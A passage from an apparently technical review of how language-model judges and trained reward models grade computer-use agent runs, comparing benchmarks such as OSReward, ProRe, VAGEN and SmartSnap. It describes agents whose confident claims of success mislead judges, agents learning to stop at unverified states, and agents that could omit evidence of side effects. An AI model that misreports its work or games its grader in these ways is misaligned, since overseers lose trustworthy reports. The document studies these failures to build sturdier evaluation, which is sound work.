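Their other tests indicate that the very low rate of false successes requires both the Universal Verifier's design and a strict model. When they ran the verifier on weaker models, its κ on the WebTailBench runs was 0.53 with GPT-4o and 0.59 with o4-mini. The older judges scored 0.31 and 0.44 with those models, so the design helps. But the verifier accepted 36% of failures with GPT-4o and 15% with o4-mini, both worse than the rate for WebVoyager's simple evaluator with GPT-5.2. A newer model is not always stricter,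 since the verifier accepted 7% of failures with GPT-5.4.

The team also tested whether an AI agent could design the judge. The human expert had written about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and reached a κ of about 0.7 after 32 experiments over three weeks. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, was given the code and the design principles but had to write the prompts from scratch. Its κ levelled off at around 0.55 after about a day. Claude Code mostly reworded the prompts to fix individual errors, while the expert derived general rules from the errors, such as separating minor flaws from critical ones.

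When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on them. Its most effective change was to show the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome. If a run scored 95% or more, that model had to name a specific critical problem before failing it. However, small gains are hard to confirm because identical prompts produced κ values from 0.64 to 0.71.

### Learning the rubric from labelled runs

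A developer who already has labelled runs can use them to improve the rubric without training the judge model. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, start with a generic rubric and let a model grade some labelled runs. The model then sees the runs it got wrong and rewrites the rubric. The system keeps the version that agrees best with the labels on a separate set of runs. One learned criterion requires the agent to complete the request, not just describe it. With this criterion, the judge caught an agent that had explained how much a customer would save by changing a booking but never made the change.

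The evidence that this reduces false successes is weak. On 52 failed customer-service runs, the learned rubric accepted 6 and the generic one accepted 9. That is a third fewer, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half as often. The difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant. Both versions also rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs. The judge was a small 7-billion-parameter model, and the agents worked through text and tool calls, not a graphical interface.

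In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on GUI agents. They used labelled runs to build a rubric for each of eight kinds of task, such as deleting something or sending a message. For each new instruction, a model picks the matching rubric and adds at most two checks, each based on explicit wording in the instruction. This limit helps prevent phantom criteria. For the Lowell task, the two checks might be that the invoice is the one for March and that the PDF is in Documents.

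The method was compared with two other judges on 1,409 runs, using ten screenshots per run and eight underlying models. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-adaptive rubrics | 86.7% | 13% | 14% |
| ZeroGUI, a fixed prompt | 85.0% | 15% | 15% |
| OS-Themis | 82.7% | 10% | 25% |

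*OS-Themis* (2026) describes a judge that divides each run into milestones and verifies them one by one. The judge accepted the fewest failures but rejected many more good runs. The adaptive rubrics improved only slightly on the fixed prompt, and their main benefit over OS-Themis is that they accept more of the good runs. When Xiong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter phone agent with reinforcement learning, the adaptive rubrics raised task success by 4.23 percentage points, the best result among the judges they compared.

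## Measuring how often judges are wrong, and why

The tests of the Universal Verifier covered one small agent on web tasks. In July 2026, Sun and colleagues published OSReward, a much broader test that ran 27 models as judges on the same 1,019 trajectories with the same prompt.

### Twenty-seven judges on the same runs

The runs took place on live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and lasted up to 100 steps. The agents used Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Senior reviewers decided the rest and threw out 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures. If the reviewers had always sided with the majority, a single annotator would have matched the final label about 92% of the time.

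Each judge received the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions from every step, and the last five screenshots. The table shows five of the judges. The hard set contains 284 of the runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and 70% of the 284 are failures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Hard set: accuracy | Hard set: success recall | Hard set: fail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
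| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge in the standard setting, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 reached 90.4% when it reasoned for longer. On the hard set, Opus is no more accurate than a judge that rejects every run, but its balanced accuracy is about 70%, compared with 50% for that judge, so its verdicts still help distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

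GPT-5.2 is strict. It rejects more than a quarter of the successful runs but catches more failures than any other judge. Qwen3-VL-30B is extremely lenient and catches only three of the 198 failures in the hard set. Like Qwen3-VL-30B, most judges (23 of 27) recognise successes more reliably than failures.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge designs on five models and found a similar ceiling on 931 phone runs. The best judge, which used Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and 48 screenshots, reached 90.9%. Among the four better designs, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the design only 11%. With the two weakest designs included, the model explained 21% and the design 49%. A poor design can therefore reduce accuracy a lot, but among reasonable designs the choice of model matters more.

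### What 90% accuracy means when most runs fail

OSReward has nearly as many successes as failures, but an agent early in training may fail nine times out of ten, which lowers precision. If a share p of runs truly succeed, and the judge has success recall s and fail recall f,

precision = p · s / (p · s + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 100 of them. With the recalls that Sun and colleagues measured on the full set, the judges would give these results:

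| Judge | Good runs accepted (of 100) | Failed runs accepted (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 100 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 177 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 70 | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100 | 483 | 17% |

Opus is right about nine runs in ten, but more than half of the runs it rewards would be failures. To reach 90% precision while accepting the same share of successful runs, it would have to reject 98.9% of failures instead of 88.9%.

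Precision alone does not determine which judge is the better source of rewards, because GRPO also depends on the gap between the average rewards for good and failed runs. With Opus as the judge, good runs earn 0.91 on average and failed runs 0.11, a gap of 0.80. The gap is 0.65 for GPT-5.2, despite its slightly higher precision, and 0.46 for Qwen3-VL-30B. If mistakes were random, even Qwen's verdicts would push the policy towards success on average, though with much more noise. But judges tend to repeat the same mistakes. For example, if a judge always accepts a Lowell run that ends at an unconfirmed export dialog, the agent will learn to stop there.

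These figures assume that both recalls stay the same when the agent and tasks change, but the recalls are different on the hard set. If all the agent's runs were like those in the hard set, Opus's precision would be about 20%. A weak agent's failures may be more obvious than those in OSReward, which would make precision higher than the table suggests. As the agent improves, its remaining failures may look more like successes.

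Judges also accept more failures when runs are longer. On runs from OSWorld, eight judges together accepted 20% of failures in shorter runs and 37% in runs of more than 16 steps. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the labels came from OSWorld's own checkers, which mark some successful runs as failures.

### Why judges accept unfinished work

Sun and colleagues had a model classify the judges' mistakes by type and people check the results. In two-thirds of the mistakes, the judge had marked an unfinished task as complete. In one case, the agent was supposed to run the command "git status". Neither the command nor any output appears in the terminal, but several judges relied on the agent's account and marked the task complete.

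This is the leading error of most judges other than GPT-5.2. Sun and colleagues describe it as the leading error of every judge, but GPT-5.2's recalls imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 good runs and wrongly accepted only about 45 failed ones.

To find out what drives the verdicts, they changed one part of the judge's input or settings at a time:

| Change | Average loss of accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
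|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show a different selection of screenshots | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Rerun the same judge with some randomness | Almost none | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots affects judges' verdicts no more than asking the same question again, but removing the text affects them far more. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, so a confident claim of success can mislead them. The judges did this even though the prompt warned that the agent's history might wrongly claim success.

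The experiment shows that judges depend on the text, but it doesn't show that the text usually misleads them. In a 60-step run, the text is the only record of everything before the last five screenshots. Removing all of it made the judges less accurate. The averages imply that about 15% of verdicts changed from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Removing only the reasoning had a smaller net effect, with about 7% becoming wrong and 5% becoming right.

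Screenshots also matter more when the judge has less text. Wang and colleagues' simple judge normally does not receive the agent's reasoning. Using GPT-5-mini, it was 87.1% accurate with three full-size screenshots and 91.2% accurate with 16 smaller ones. Accuracy fell to 86.6% with 192 tiny screenshots, presumably because they were too small to read.

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the agent's account more directly in *ZeroGUI*, a system that trains desktop and phone agents on generated tasks, with a model as the judge. On a set of hand-labelled runs, showing the judge the agent's responses raised its success recall from 61.7% to 74.5% but lowered its precision from 53.7% to 44.3%. For every 100 successful runs in the set, the judge accepted about 94 failed runs when it saw the responses and 53 when it didn't. This is good evidence that an agent's claims can make a judge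 more lenient, although the judge was a 32-billion-parameter model from early 2025.

A run that looks competent can apparently mislead a judge even when no agent claims success. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked people to record themselves doing pairs of similar desktop tasks, then swapped the instructions. In the Lowell example, the judge would see a competent recording of someone marking the April invoice as paid and be asked whether the person had completed the March task. The recordings contain no written reasoning, yet on the harder part of the benchmark Qwen 3.6 35B accepted 56% of the mismatched recordings, along with 95% of the correct ones.

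Judges that rely on text can also be strict. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges graded 292 web runs from AgentRewardBench using the agent's actions and reasoning and a text version of the final page, without screenshots. The general-purpose models were strict, with precision of 77% to 89% and success recall of only 35% to 65%. They may have rejected successful runs because the page text did not contain enough evidence.

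The wording of the prompt also affects a judge's errors. For *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent team collected 272 desktop runs and tried different prompts with the same models. With a prompt from ZeroGUI, the judge must describe each screenshot and then decide whether the run succeeded. With a stricter prompt, it must also find redundant steps and the first error. Switching Qwen2.5-VL-32B from the ZeroGUI prompt to the stricter one raised its fail recall from 65.2% to 82.0% and lowered its success recall from 80.6% to 69.1%. Overall accuracy rose by less than three points. A developer can therefore make a judge stricter quite easily, but it will usually reject some successful runs that it would have accepted before.

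Side effects are particularly hard for judges to catch. AgentHorizon put a recording in its harder set if three test models often misjudged it. About 52% of the recordings with a harmful side effect were in that set, compared with 20% of those that missed the main goal. Sun and colleagues also asked judges to rate whether successful runs had stayed within the user's request. The best judge scored 58.7%, compared with the 50% that giving every run the same rating would score. A judge that can tell whether the Lowell invoice is marked as paid may still miss an unrequested change elsewhere.

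### Repeated verdicts and voting

If rerunning a judge flips 6% to 9% of its verdicts, the flips have little effect on a benchmark average but matter more in training. Assuming flips are independent, regrading a GRPO group of eight attempts has a 39% to 53% chance of changing at least one reward.

Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote among the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. In practice, judges tend to fail on the same runs. The top judges agreed with one another with a κ of about 0.71, and judges from different companies agreed nearly as often as judges from the same company.

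Sun and colleagues also report that, on 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right. They take this as a sign that weighting judges by confidence could work better than voting. This is weak evidence, because a pool with one judge that accepts every run and another that rejects every run would reach 100%.

Unanimous voting improves precision more. *CUARewardBench* combines one verdict from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using the strict prompt, with two from GLM-4.5V, one with each prompt. It gives a final verdict only if all three agree. The counts below follow from the published rates for the 139 good and 133 failed runs.

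| Method | Good runs accepted | Good runs rejected | Failed runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, ZeroGUI prompt | 129 | 10 | 39 | 94 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 107 | 32 | 22 | 111 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 120 | 19 | 27 | 106 | 0 |
| Unanimous vote of three | 79 | 6 | 9 | 84 | 94 |

The majority vote was 83.1% accurate, about one point better than GLM-4.5V with the ZeroGUI prompt (82.0%). The gain on the other benchmark was also about one point. The unanimous vote left 35% of runs undecided and was right on 92% of the rest. If an agent succeeded in 10% of its attempts and the error rates stayed the same, 48% of the runs accepted by the unanimous vote would be real successes, compared with 32% for the majority vote.

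A majority vote has to decide every run, so it corrects a mistake only when most of the judges are right. A unanimous vote avoids the disputed runs, where mistakes are more common, but it can't remove mistakes that all the judges share, and 15 of those remained here. The choice of judges also matters. With the strict prompt, GLM-4.5V accepted 22 failed runs by itself. Requiring two judgments from the same model to agree left 17, while requiring Qwen to agree as well left 9.

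The benchmark also has 346 labelled steps, which the team chose because they had a large effect on whether the run succeeded. Judges find these harder, and no single judge got more than 67.9% right. Requiring a unanimous vote raised precision to 81.7%, but the judges agreed on a verdict for only about 45% of the steps.

The Youtu-Agent team did not use the unanimous vote in training. They warn that it might systematically discard valuable examples, which seems likely if the undecided runs are the difficult ones.

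Yang and colleagues did train agents with unanimous voting in ZeroGUI, but they count any disagreement as a failure. The system asks the same model four times and gives a reward of 1 only if every answer is "success". If the model accepts a good Lowell run three times and rejects it once, ZeroGUI gives the run a reward of 0, while the Youtu-Agent method would leave it out.

On the hand-labelled runs, this vote raised precision from 53.7% to 61.5% and lowered success recall from 61.7% to 51.1%. It removed about 40% of the false successes and 17% of the correct acceptances. The four answers were far from independent. If each had independently had a 61.7% chance of accepting a successful run, all four would have accepted only 14% of those runs, rather than 51.1%.

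Yang and colleagues then trained a separate agent with each version of the judge and tested the agents on tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and the media player VLC:

| Judge used for training | Precision | Success recall | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent's responses, one query | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Without the responses, one query | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Without the responses, unanimous vote of four | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

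The agents did better as precision rose, even though the judge recognised fewer of their successes. This supports the view that false successes do more harm in training than rejected good runs. However, the differences are small, and the untrained agent's score on the full OSWorld benchmark varied by about one point between repeated tests.

High precision is less useful for comparing agents. Wang and colleagues tested how well 30 combinations of judge design and model ranked phone agents. A judge's F1 score correlated at 0.90 with the quality of its ranking, but its precision did not predict ranking quality at all. A very strict judge can underrate some agents more than others, so the best judge for training an agent may be poor at measuring its progress. Quinn and colleagues, by contrast, argue that false successes, rather than overall agreement, determine whether a judge is safe to use,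 partly because false successes hide regressions in evaluation.

### Longer runs and newer models

AgentHorizon, from October 2026, tests judges on much longer runs, with a median of 121 steps. Even human reviewers could not resolve their doubts about 327 of the 850 matched recordings of these runs, so Lù and colleagues did not use those recordings as examples of success.

Some models were tested as judges in two setups. A direct judge received the whole recording at once, with up to 300 screenshots. An agentic judge used a coding tool to search the recording and open the screenshots it needed. The table shows results on the 528 harder items.

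| Judge | Method | Balanced accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Agentic | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 68.6% | 56.4% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agentic | 76.0% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Agentic | 70.4% | 75.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Direct | 77.6% | 93.8% | 61.5% |

Searching the recording helped GPT-5.5 but made Qwen worse, so tools are useful only if the model can work out where to look. GPT-5.5 was also much stricter here than on OSReward, where it accepted 91.8% of good runs. This is another reason not to assume a judge's error rates will carry over to new tasks.

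Neither benchmark includes newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about them. Its 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam, are easy for people. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

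Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols. Judges have similar trouble with screens. Of the 53 mistakes the Youtu-Agent team examined, 16 came from misreading a screenshot. On OSReward's hard set, judges were worse at catching an agent's perception errors than its planning errors, which are easier to spot in the text.

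These results suggest that newer judges will still sometimes misread a screen or give different verdicts on nearly identical runs. They don't give an error rate for those judges, because the exam consists of isolated questions and Kelly and colleagues built it from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

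## Letting the grader inspect the live application

A judge that works from a recording can misread the evidence, or the recording may not contain it. In the Lowell task, the agent may click Export and see the dialog close without the PDF ever appearing on the screen. A stronger model can correct a misreading but cannot recover a fact that no screenshot shows, so several teams let the judge open the application or its files after the agent stops.

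### Missing and misread evidence

Cui and colleagues describe a case where the screenshots lacked the evidence needed to judge success. An agent had to turn on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu. It opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success, although the switch was still off.

In a case from Dai and colleagues, an agent correctly moved a note called "shy_king_copy.md" to another folder, but the judge rejected the run because the old folder still contained a file called "final_shy_king_copy.md". Looking in the new folder confirmed the move, so live access can help with misreadings too, although a closer look at the recording might have been enough.

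*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 321 desktop tasks by the evidence needed to grade them. For 192 tasks, the grader has to inspect a file the agent produced, and for 89 it has to check a setting or some other hidden state. The other 40 can usually be judged from the screen. The Youtu-Agent team, however, attributed only one of 53 judging errors to missing evidence. Both findings can be true because an export that looks normal usually does produce a file, so a judge that assumes the file exists is usually right.

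### ProRe: planned probes and claims

Dai and colleagues published ProRe in September 2025. It combines a general-purpose reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a phone-operating agent called V-Droid, which acts as the prober. ProRe grades a run in four steps:

1. The reasoning model works out what the screen should show if the task succeeded, and writes a probing task of at most 20 words. For "take one photo", the probing task is to find the most recent photo in the gallery.
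2. After the agent stops, the prober carries out this task on the same device.
3. A model summarises the agent's run and the prober's run as short claims, each linked to the steps that support it.
4. The reasoning model discards claims about anything the prober itself changed. It then decides whether the remaining claims confirm or contradict the agent's, and gives a verdict.

In the Lowell task, the agent might claim that it exported the March invoice, while the prober claims that the new PDF has twelve pages. The run would fail because the two claims contradict each other.

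The method relies on tasks being easier to check than to do. On AndroidWorld, V-Droid completed 66.7% of the probing tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7 steps.

Dai and colleagues tested ProRe on more than 3,000 runs from three phone benchmarks. On AndroidWorld, its accuracy averaged 93.7% across three agents. The best baseline, a judge called StepCritic that received the whole run, averaged 88.4%. F1 rose from 63.6% to 83.0%, but about four-fifths of that gain came from one weak agent with only about nine successful runs. On the other two phone benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.5 and 3.0 points. In a small test on 100 OSWorld tasks, it rose from 88% to 92%.

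Dai and colleagues tested ProRe by letting agents retry a task until the grader accepted an attempt; they did not train an agent with it. The success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o rose by 22.4 points, but only 4.3 points of that gain went beyond what retrying with other judges achieved. ProRe cost $0.063 per run, compared with $0.017 for StepCritic. The researchers argue that more accurate verdicts waste fewer runs. They estimate that collecting 1,000 correctly identified successes would cost $1,749 with ProRe and $1,767 with StepCritic, a saving of 1%.

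### VAGEN: the recording first, then the machine

Cui and colleagues object that ProRe probes even when the recording already contains the answer, and that its reasoning model plans the probes without seeing the run. Their own system, VAGEN, dates from February 2026 and gives one model access to both the recording and the live machine. The model starts with the cheapest evidence and stops when it has enough:

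1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions, since judges tend to rely too much on the agent's account.
2. If the result is still unclear, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If those don't settle it, the model probes the machine with shell commands, Python code, or the mouse and keyboard.

In the Do Not Disturb case, VAGEN found nothing decisive in the earlier screenshots and moved to the live desktop. It opened the wrong menu, closed it, found the right panel and saw that the switch was off. It then confirmed this with shell commands.

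The table shows how accurately the three graders judged OSWorld runs by a strong agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and a weak one (UI-TARS-1.5-7B). The graders all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 too. People had rechecked the runs that the benchmark's own checkers marked as failures.

| Grader | Strong agent's runs | Weak agent's runs | Screenshots per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI's judge, recording only | 83.7% | 86.7% | 14–15 |
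| ProRe | 87.3% | 88.4% | 24 |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% | 11–12 |

On the weak agent's runs, the published rates imply that VAGEN marked about 5% of failed runs as successes, compared with 10% for ZeroGUI's judge. If an agent succeeded in one run out of eight, 72% of the runs VAGEN rewarded would be real successes, compared with 52% for ZeroGUI's judge.

Part of this advantage comes from VAGEN's better use of the recording. Cui and colleagues removed the probing tools to isolate the value of live access. VAGEN's agreement with OSWorld's checkers fell from 83.1% to 78.5% on the strong agent's runs and from 85.0% to 79.2% on the weak agent's. On AndroidWorld, VAGEN led ProRe by only two runs in 116 for each agent.

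The team also trained UI-TARS with GRPO on 6,000 generated desktop tasks. The model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the grader and to 30.5% with ProRe. VAGEN used fewer screenshots than ZeroGUI's judge but wrote about 25% to 45% more text. It also took 15 to 17 steps to reach each verdict, and the machine has to stay available until it finishes.

### SmartSnap: the agent collects the evidence

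*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has the agent being trained collect the evidence. When the agent finishes, it submits the numbers of the steps that prove its success. A judge then grades the run from the actions at those steps, the screen that followed each one, and the agent's final message. If the run contains no good proof, the agent can take extra steps to create some. For example, after installing a browser extension, it can look for the new icon in the toolbar. In the Lowell task, it could open the PDF.

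The judge, DeepSeek-R1, grades the evidence three times, and at least two verdicts must be positive. The agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if the evidence shows that it failed, and another 0.8 for success.

Cai and colleagues trained agents on 726 phone tasks and tested them on the 138 tasks of AndroidLab, using text descriptions of screens instead of screenshots. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate stronger models first raised its success rate from 10.1% to 26.8%. Reinforcement learning then added 9.4 points, bringing it to 36.2%, but added only 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Cai and colleagues did not compare SmartSnap with another grader during training or measure how often its verdicts were right. They gave no cost per verdict, but the judge has little to process because agents learned to submit about 1.5 pieces of evidence on average.

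An agent may choose only evidence that flatters it, and Cai and colleagues use three safeguards against this. The agent's description of its work does not count as evidence, a penalty discourages it from submitting too much material, and the judge must assume that anything not shown did not happen. This last rule works well for required steps, because an agent that never shows the PDF gets no credit for it, but it also lets the agent hide side effects. If the agent also deleted an email, it can leave that step out, and the judge must assume that the deletion did not happen. A developer who uses this method therefore needs a separate check of the whole run for side effects.

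Cui and colleagues also point out that a developer must train an existing agent to submit evidence before using SmartSnap to grade it.

### What can go wrong with a probe

**The environment may be gone.** Like a hand-written checker, the judge needs the machine in the state the agent left it. A developer can probe that state immediately, save a snapshot of it, or replay the recorded actions. In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues restored an Android snapshot in about 15 seconds, and one grading pass then took about 100 seconds. Cui and colleagues consider virtual machine snapshots slow and bulky, and warn that replaying the same actions may not produce the same result. But Shi and colleagues replayed 327 desktop runs three times and discarded only six as unstable. Replaying is less suitable for tasks that use live websites or send messages to real people.

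The prober may change the result it is checking. Suppose the agent marked Lowell's invoice as paid but forgot to save the workbook. If the prober closes the workbook and saves it when prompted, it completes the task itself and then finds the correct value on disk. ProRe's filter discards claims about the prober's own actions, but it can't undo the save. Cui and colleagues tell the model to make no changes and have a second model call check its actions. They found that VAGEN did only slightly worse without these restrictions, but they still recommend a sandbox with limited permissions. Sun and colleagues enforce the rule in code by limiting their judge to a fixed list of read commands and comparing the relevant files before and after the inspection.

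Testing a probing judge's accuracy can also hide this problem. Shi and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy for their interactive judge, but they ran the benchmark's checkers after the judge finished probing. They chose this order because replays can drift and they wanted to compare each verdict with the state the judge had inspected. But if a probe had saved the workbook, the checker would also have counted the run as a success. It is safer to record the correct verdict before probing begins.

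**The prober may fail.** V-Droid failed about a third of its probing tasks. If a prober cannot find a PDF, the judge may wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist. When Dai and colleagues added planned probes to their judge, false successes fell from 7.7% of all runs to 1.7%, but wrongly rejected successes rose from 3.4% to 6.9%. Comparing claims brought both rates to 3.4%. With the small model Qwen3-VL-4B as the prober, the judge's accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 88.8% without probing.

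Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who built a different system also called *VeriCUA*, provide more evidence of this problem. When they ran VAGEN on a 4-billion-parameter model, it agreed with the checkers on 64.0% of runs, averaged over three benchmarks. ZeroGUI's judge, which only reads the recording, agreed on 65.2% with the same model.

Wang and colleagues attribute many failures to poor instructions for the prober. In one task, the agent had to disable the Presenter Console in a slideshow program. A prober told only to check whether the console was disabled searched for nine steps without finding the setting. When it was also told to look under Tools and then Options, it needed two steps.

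They therefore trained the model that writes these instructions and decides when to stop. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 without probing and 0.7 with it, while a wrong verdict earns −0.7 without probing and −0.3 with it. If a probe would make the verdict 90% reliable, probing raises the expected reward only when the model's confidence without it is below about 76%. Training raised average agreement from 69.6% to 74.1%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt.

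The effect on agents was small. Before training, an agent solved 123 of 280 OSWorld tasks at least once in four attempts. It solved 127 after training with ZeroGUI's judge, 128 with the untrained version of VeriCUA and 132 with the trained version. The trained version requested a probe on only about 4% of the agent's training runs, so most rewards still came from the recording.

### Using the interface or reading the data

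A judge can inspect an application by clicking through it, as ProRe's does, or by reading its files and databases with code. Code is quicker and more exact, but it needs access to the data and must read the right files or records. Reading the data this way is usually possible on a virtual machine, a phone emulator with full access or a website the developer hosts, and state-reading programs such as those in *OpenComputer* make it easier. Clicking through the interface doesn't require this access, so it also works on closed applications and other companies' websites, as long as the judge can use the agent's session.

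Sun and colleagues tested their judge on 74 AndroidWorld runs. It recognised 19 of the 33 successes when it could only look at the interface, and 29 when it could also use code to read files and databases. In both cases it accepted 3 of the 41 failures as successes.

VAGEN's results seem to show the opposite. Removing its mouse and keyboard lowered accuracy by about four points, while removing shell commands and Python lowered it by about one point or less. This is probably because VAGEN can open menus and move between windows to reach the evidence, so reading data adds less than it does for the judge built by Sun and colleagues, which can only view the screen the agent left behind.

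Code also fails if it checks the wrong place. Sun and colleagues compared their judge, which inspects the application first, with scripts that a model wrote without inspecting it. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, the scripts accepted 21.7% of failed runs and the judge accepted 5.4%. The judge gave no verdict on 30% of these runs because the evidence was insufficient. With those runs counted as failures, it recognised 60.0% of successful runs, compared with 72.5% for the scripts.

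The two methods also work well together. On a set of difficult AndroidWorld runs, combining three passes that mainly used code gave 80.9% agreement with the benchmark's checkers. Replacing one of them with a pass that also used screenshots and images raised agreement to 84.3%. In the Lowell task, a judge that opened the PDF after running the code checks could catch the cut-off amount that the hand-written checker missed.

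## Training a reward model to grade whole runs

Live inspection occupies a machine for every verdict, and the strongest judges cost several cents a run even when they only read the recording. A developer who needs tens of thousands of verdicts can instead train a smaller model, called an outcome reward model, on labelled runs. This model is cheap to run, but someone has to supply the labels.

### From labelled runs to a grader

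The developer first collects runs from several agents, because a reward model trained on only one agent's runs might learn that agent's habits instead of what success looks like.

The labels can come from people, checkers or judges. Labelling by hand is slow. Sun and colleagues took roughly 800 hours to label 1,019 runs for OSReward, and at that rate 70,000 runs would take about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work. Checkers are quick but cover only the tasks they were written for. Judges can label any run, but they are often too lenient.

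The training set also needs a reasonable balance of successes and failures. If nine in ten runs failed, the model could score well by rejecting nearly every run. In practice, failures are often scarcer, because most public collections consist of successful demonstrations recorded to train agents.

An even split of successes and failures also makes the model's scores too optimistic for a weak agent. Suppose the model gives a run an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, and such scores are accurate on the balanced set. If the agent in training succeeds one time in eight, the starting odds are 1 to 7 instead of even, so the true odds for this run are 4 to 7, or a 36% chance. For the developer to be 80% sure that a run succeeded, the model would have to score it at about 97%.

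The model can return a number or a written verdict. A number lets the developer move the threshold for acceptance. A written verdict, with a short explanation followed by "success" or "fail", takes longer to produce but gives a reviewer something to check. For a number, the standard training loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 for a success label and 0 for a failure label, and p is the model's estimated probability of success. Suppose an agent in the Lowell task changed the status cell but never saved the workbook, so y is 0. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, a score of 0.6 gives 0.92, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.11. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence. If the label is wrong, a confident, correct score produces the same large loss as a confident mistake.

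For a written verdict, the loss applies to every word of the example answer:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | run, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The verdict is only one of the words wₜ, so most of this loss concerns the wording of the explanation. A second stage of reinforcement learning can then reward the verdict alone.

The last step is to test the reward model, preferably on tasks, applications and agents that were left out of training, with labels from a different source than the training labels. If the developer splits the runs at random instead, attempts at the same task may end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising the task.

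### Early trained graders

*WebRL* (2024) describes an early system for training web agents with an outcome reward model. The system turns failed attempts into new tasks that have no hand-written checker, so the reward model has to grade them. *WebRL* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agent improved from 4.8% to 42.4% on WebArena-Lite. The system also introduced a new curriculum and a new training method, so the gain doesn't show how accurate the reward model was.

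In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on very little data. They had two agents attempt 43 Chrome tasks from OSWorld and prompted GPT-4o to caption the screenshots, reason about each run and give a verdict. They kept an annotation only if the verdict matched OSWorld's checker, which left 860 runs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these runs and on 1,000 descriptions of how the screen changed after an action. The resulting grader, the World State Model, reads all the screenshots in a run and also identifies the first wrong step, which SEAgent uses for step-level rewards.

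The table shows the precision of its verdicts:

| Grader | Screenshots | Web runs from AgentRewardBench | All OSWorld software | OSWorld professional and office software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | Last only | 64.1% | 37.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | All | 25.4% | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| World State Model | All | 71.6% | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | All | 72.1% | 74.6% | 70.4% |

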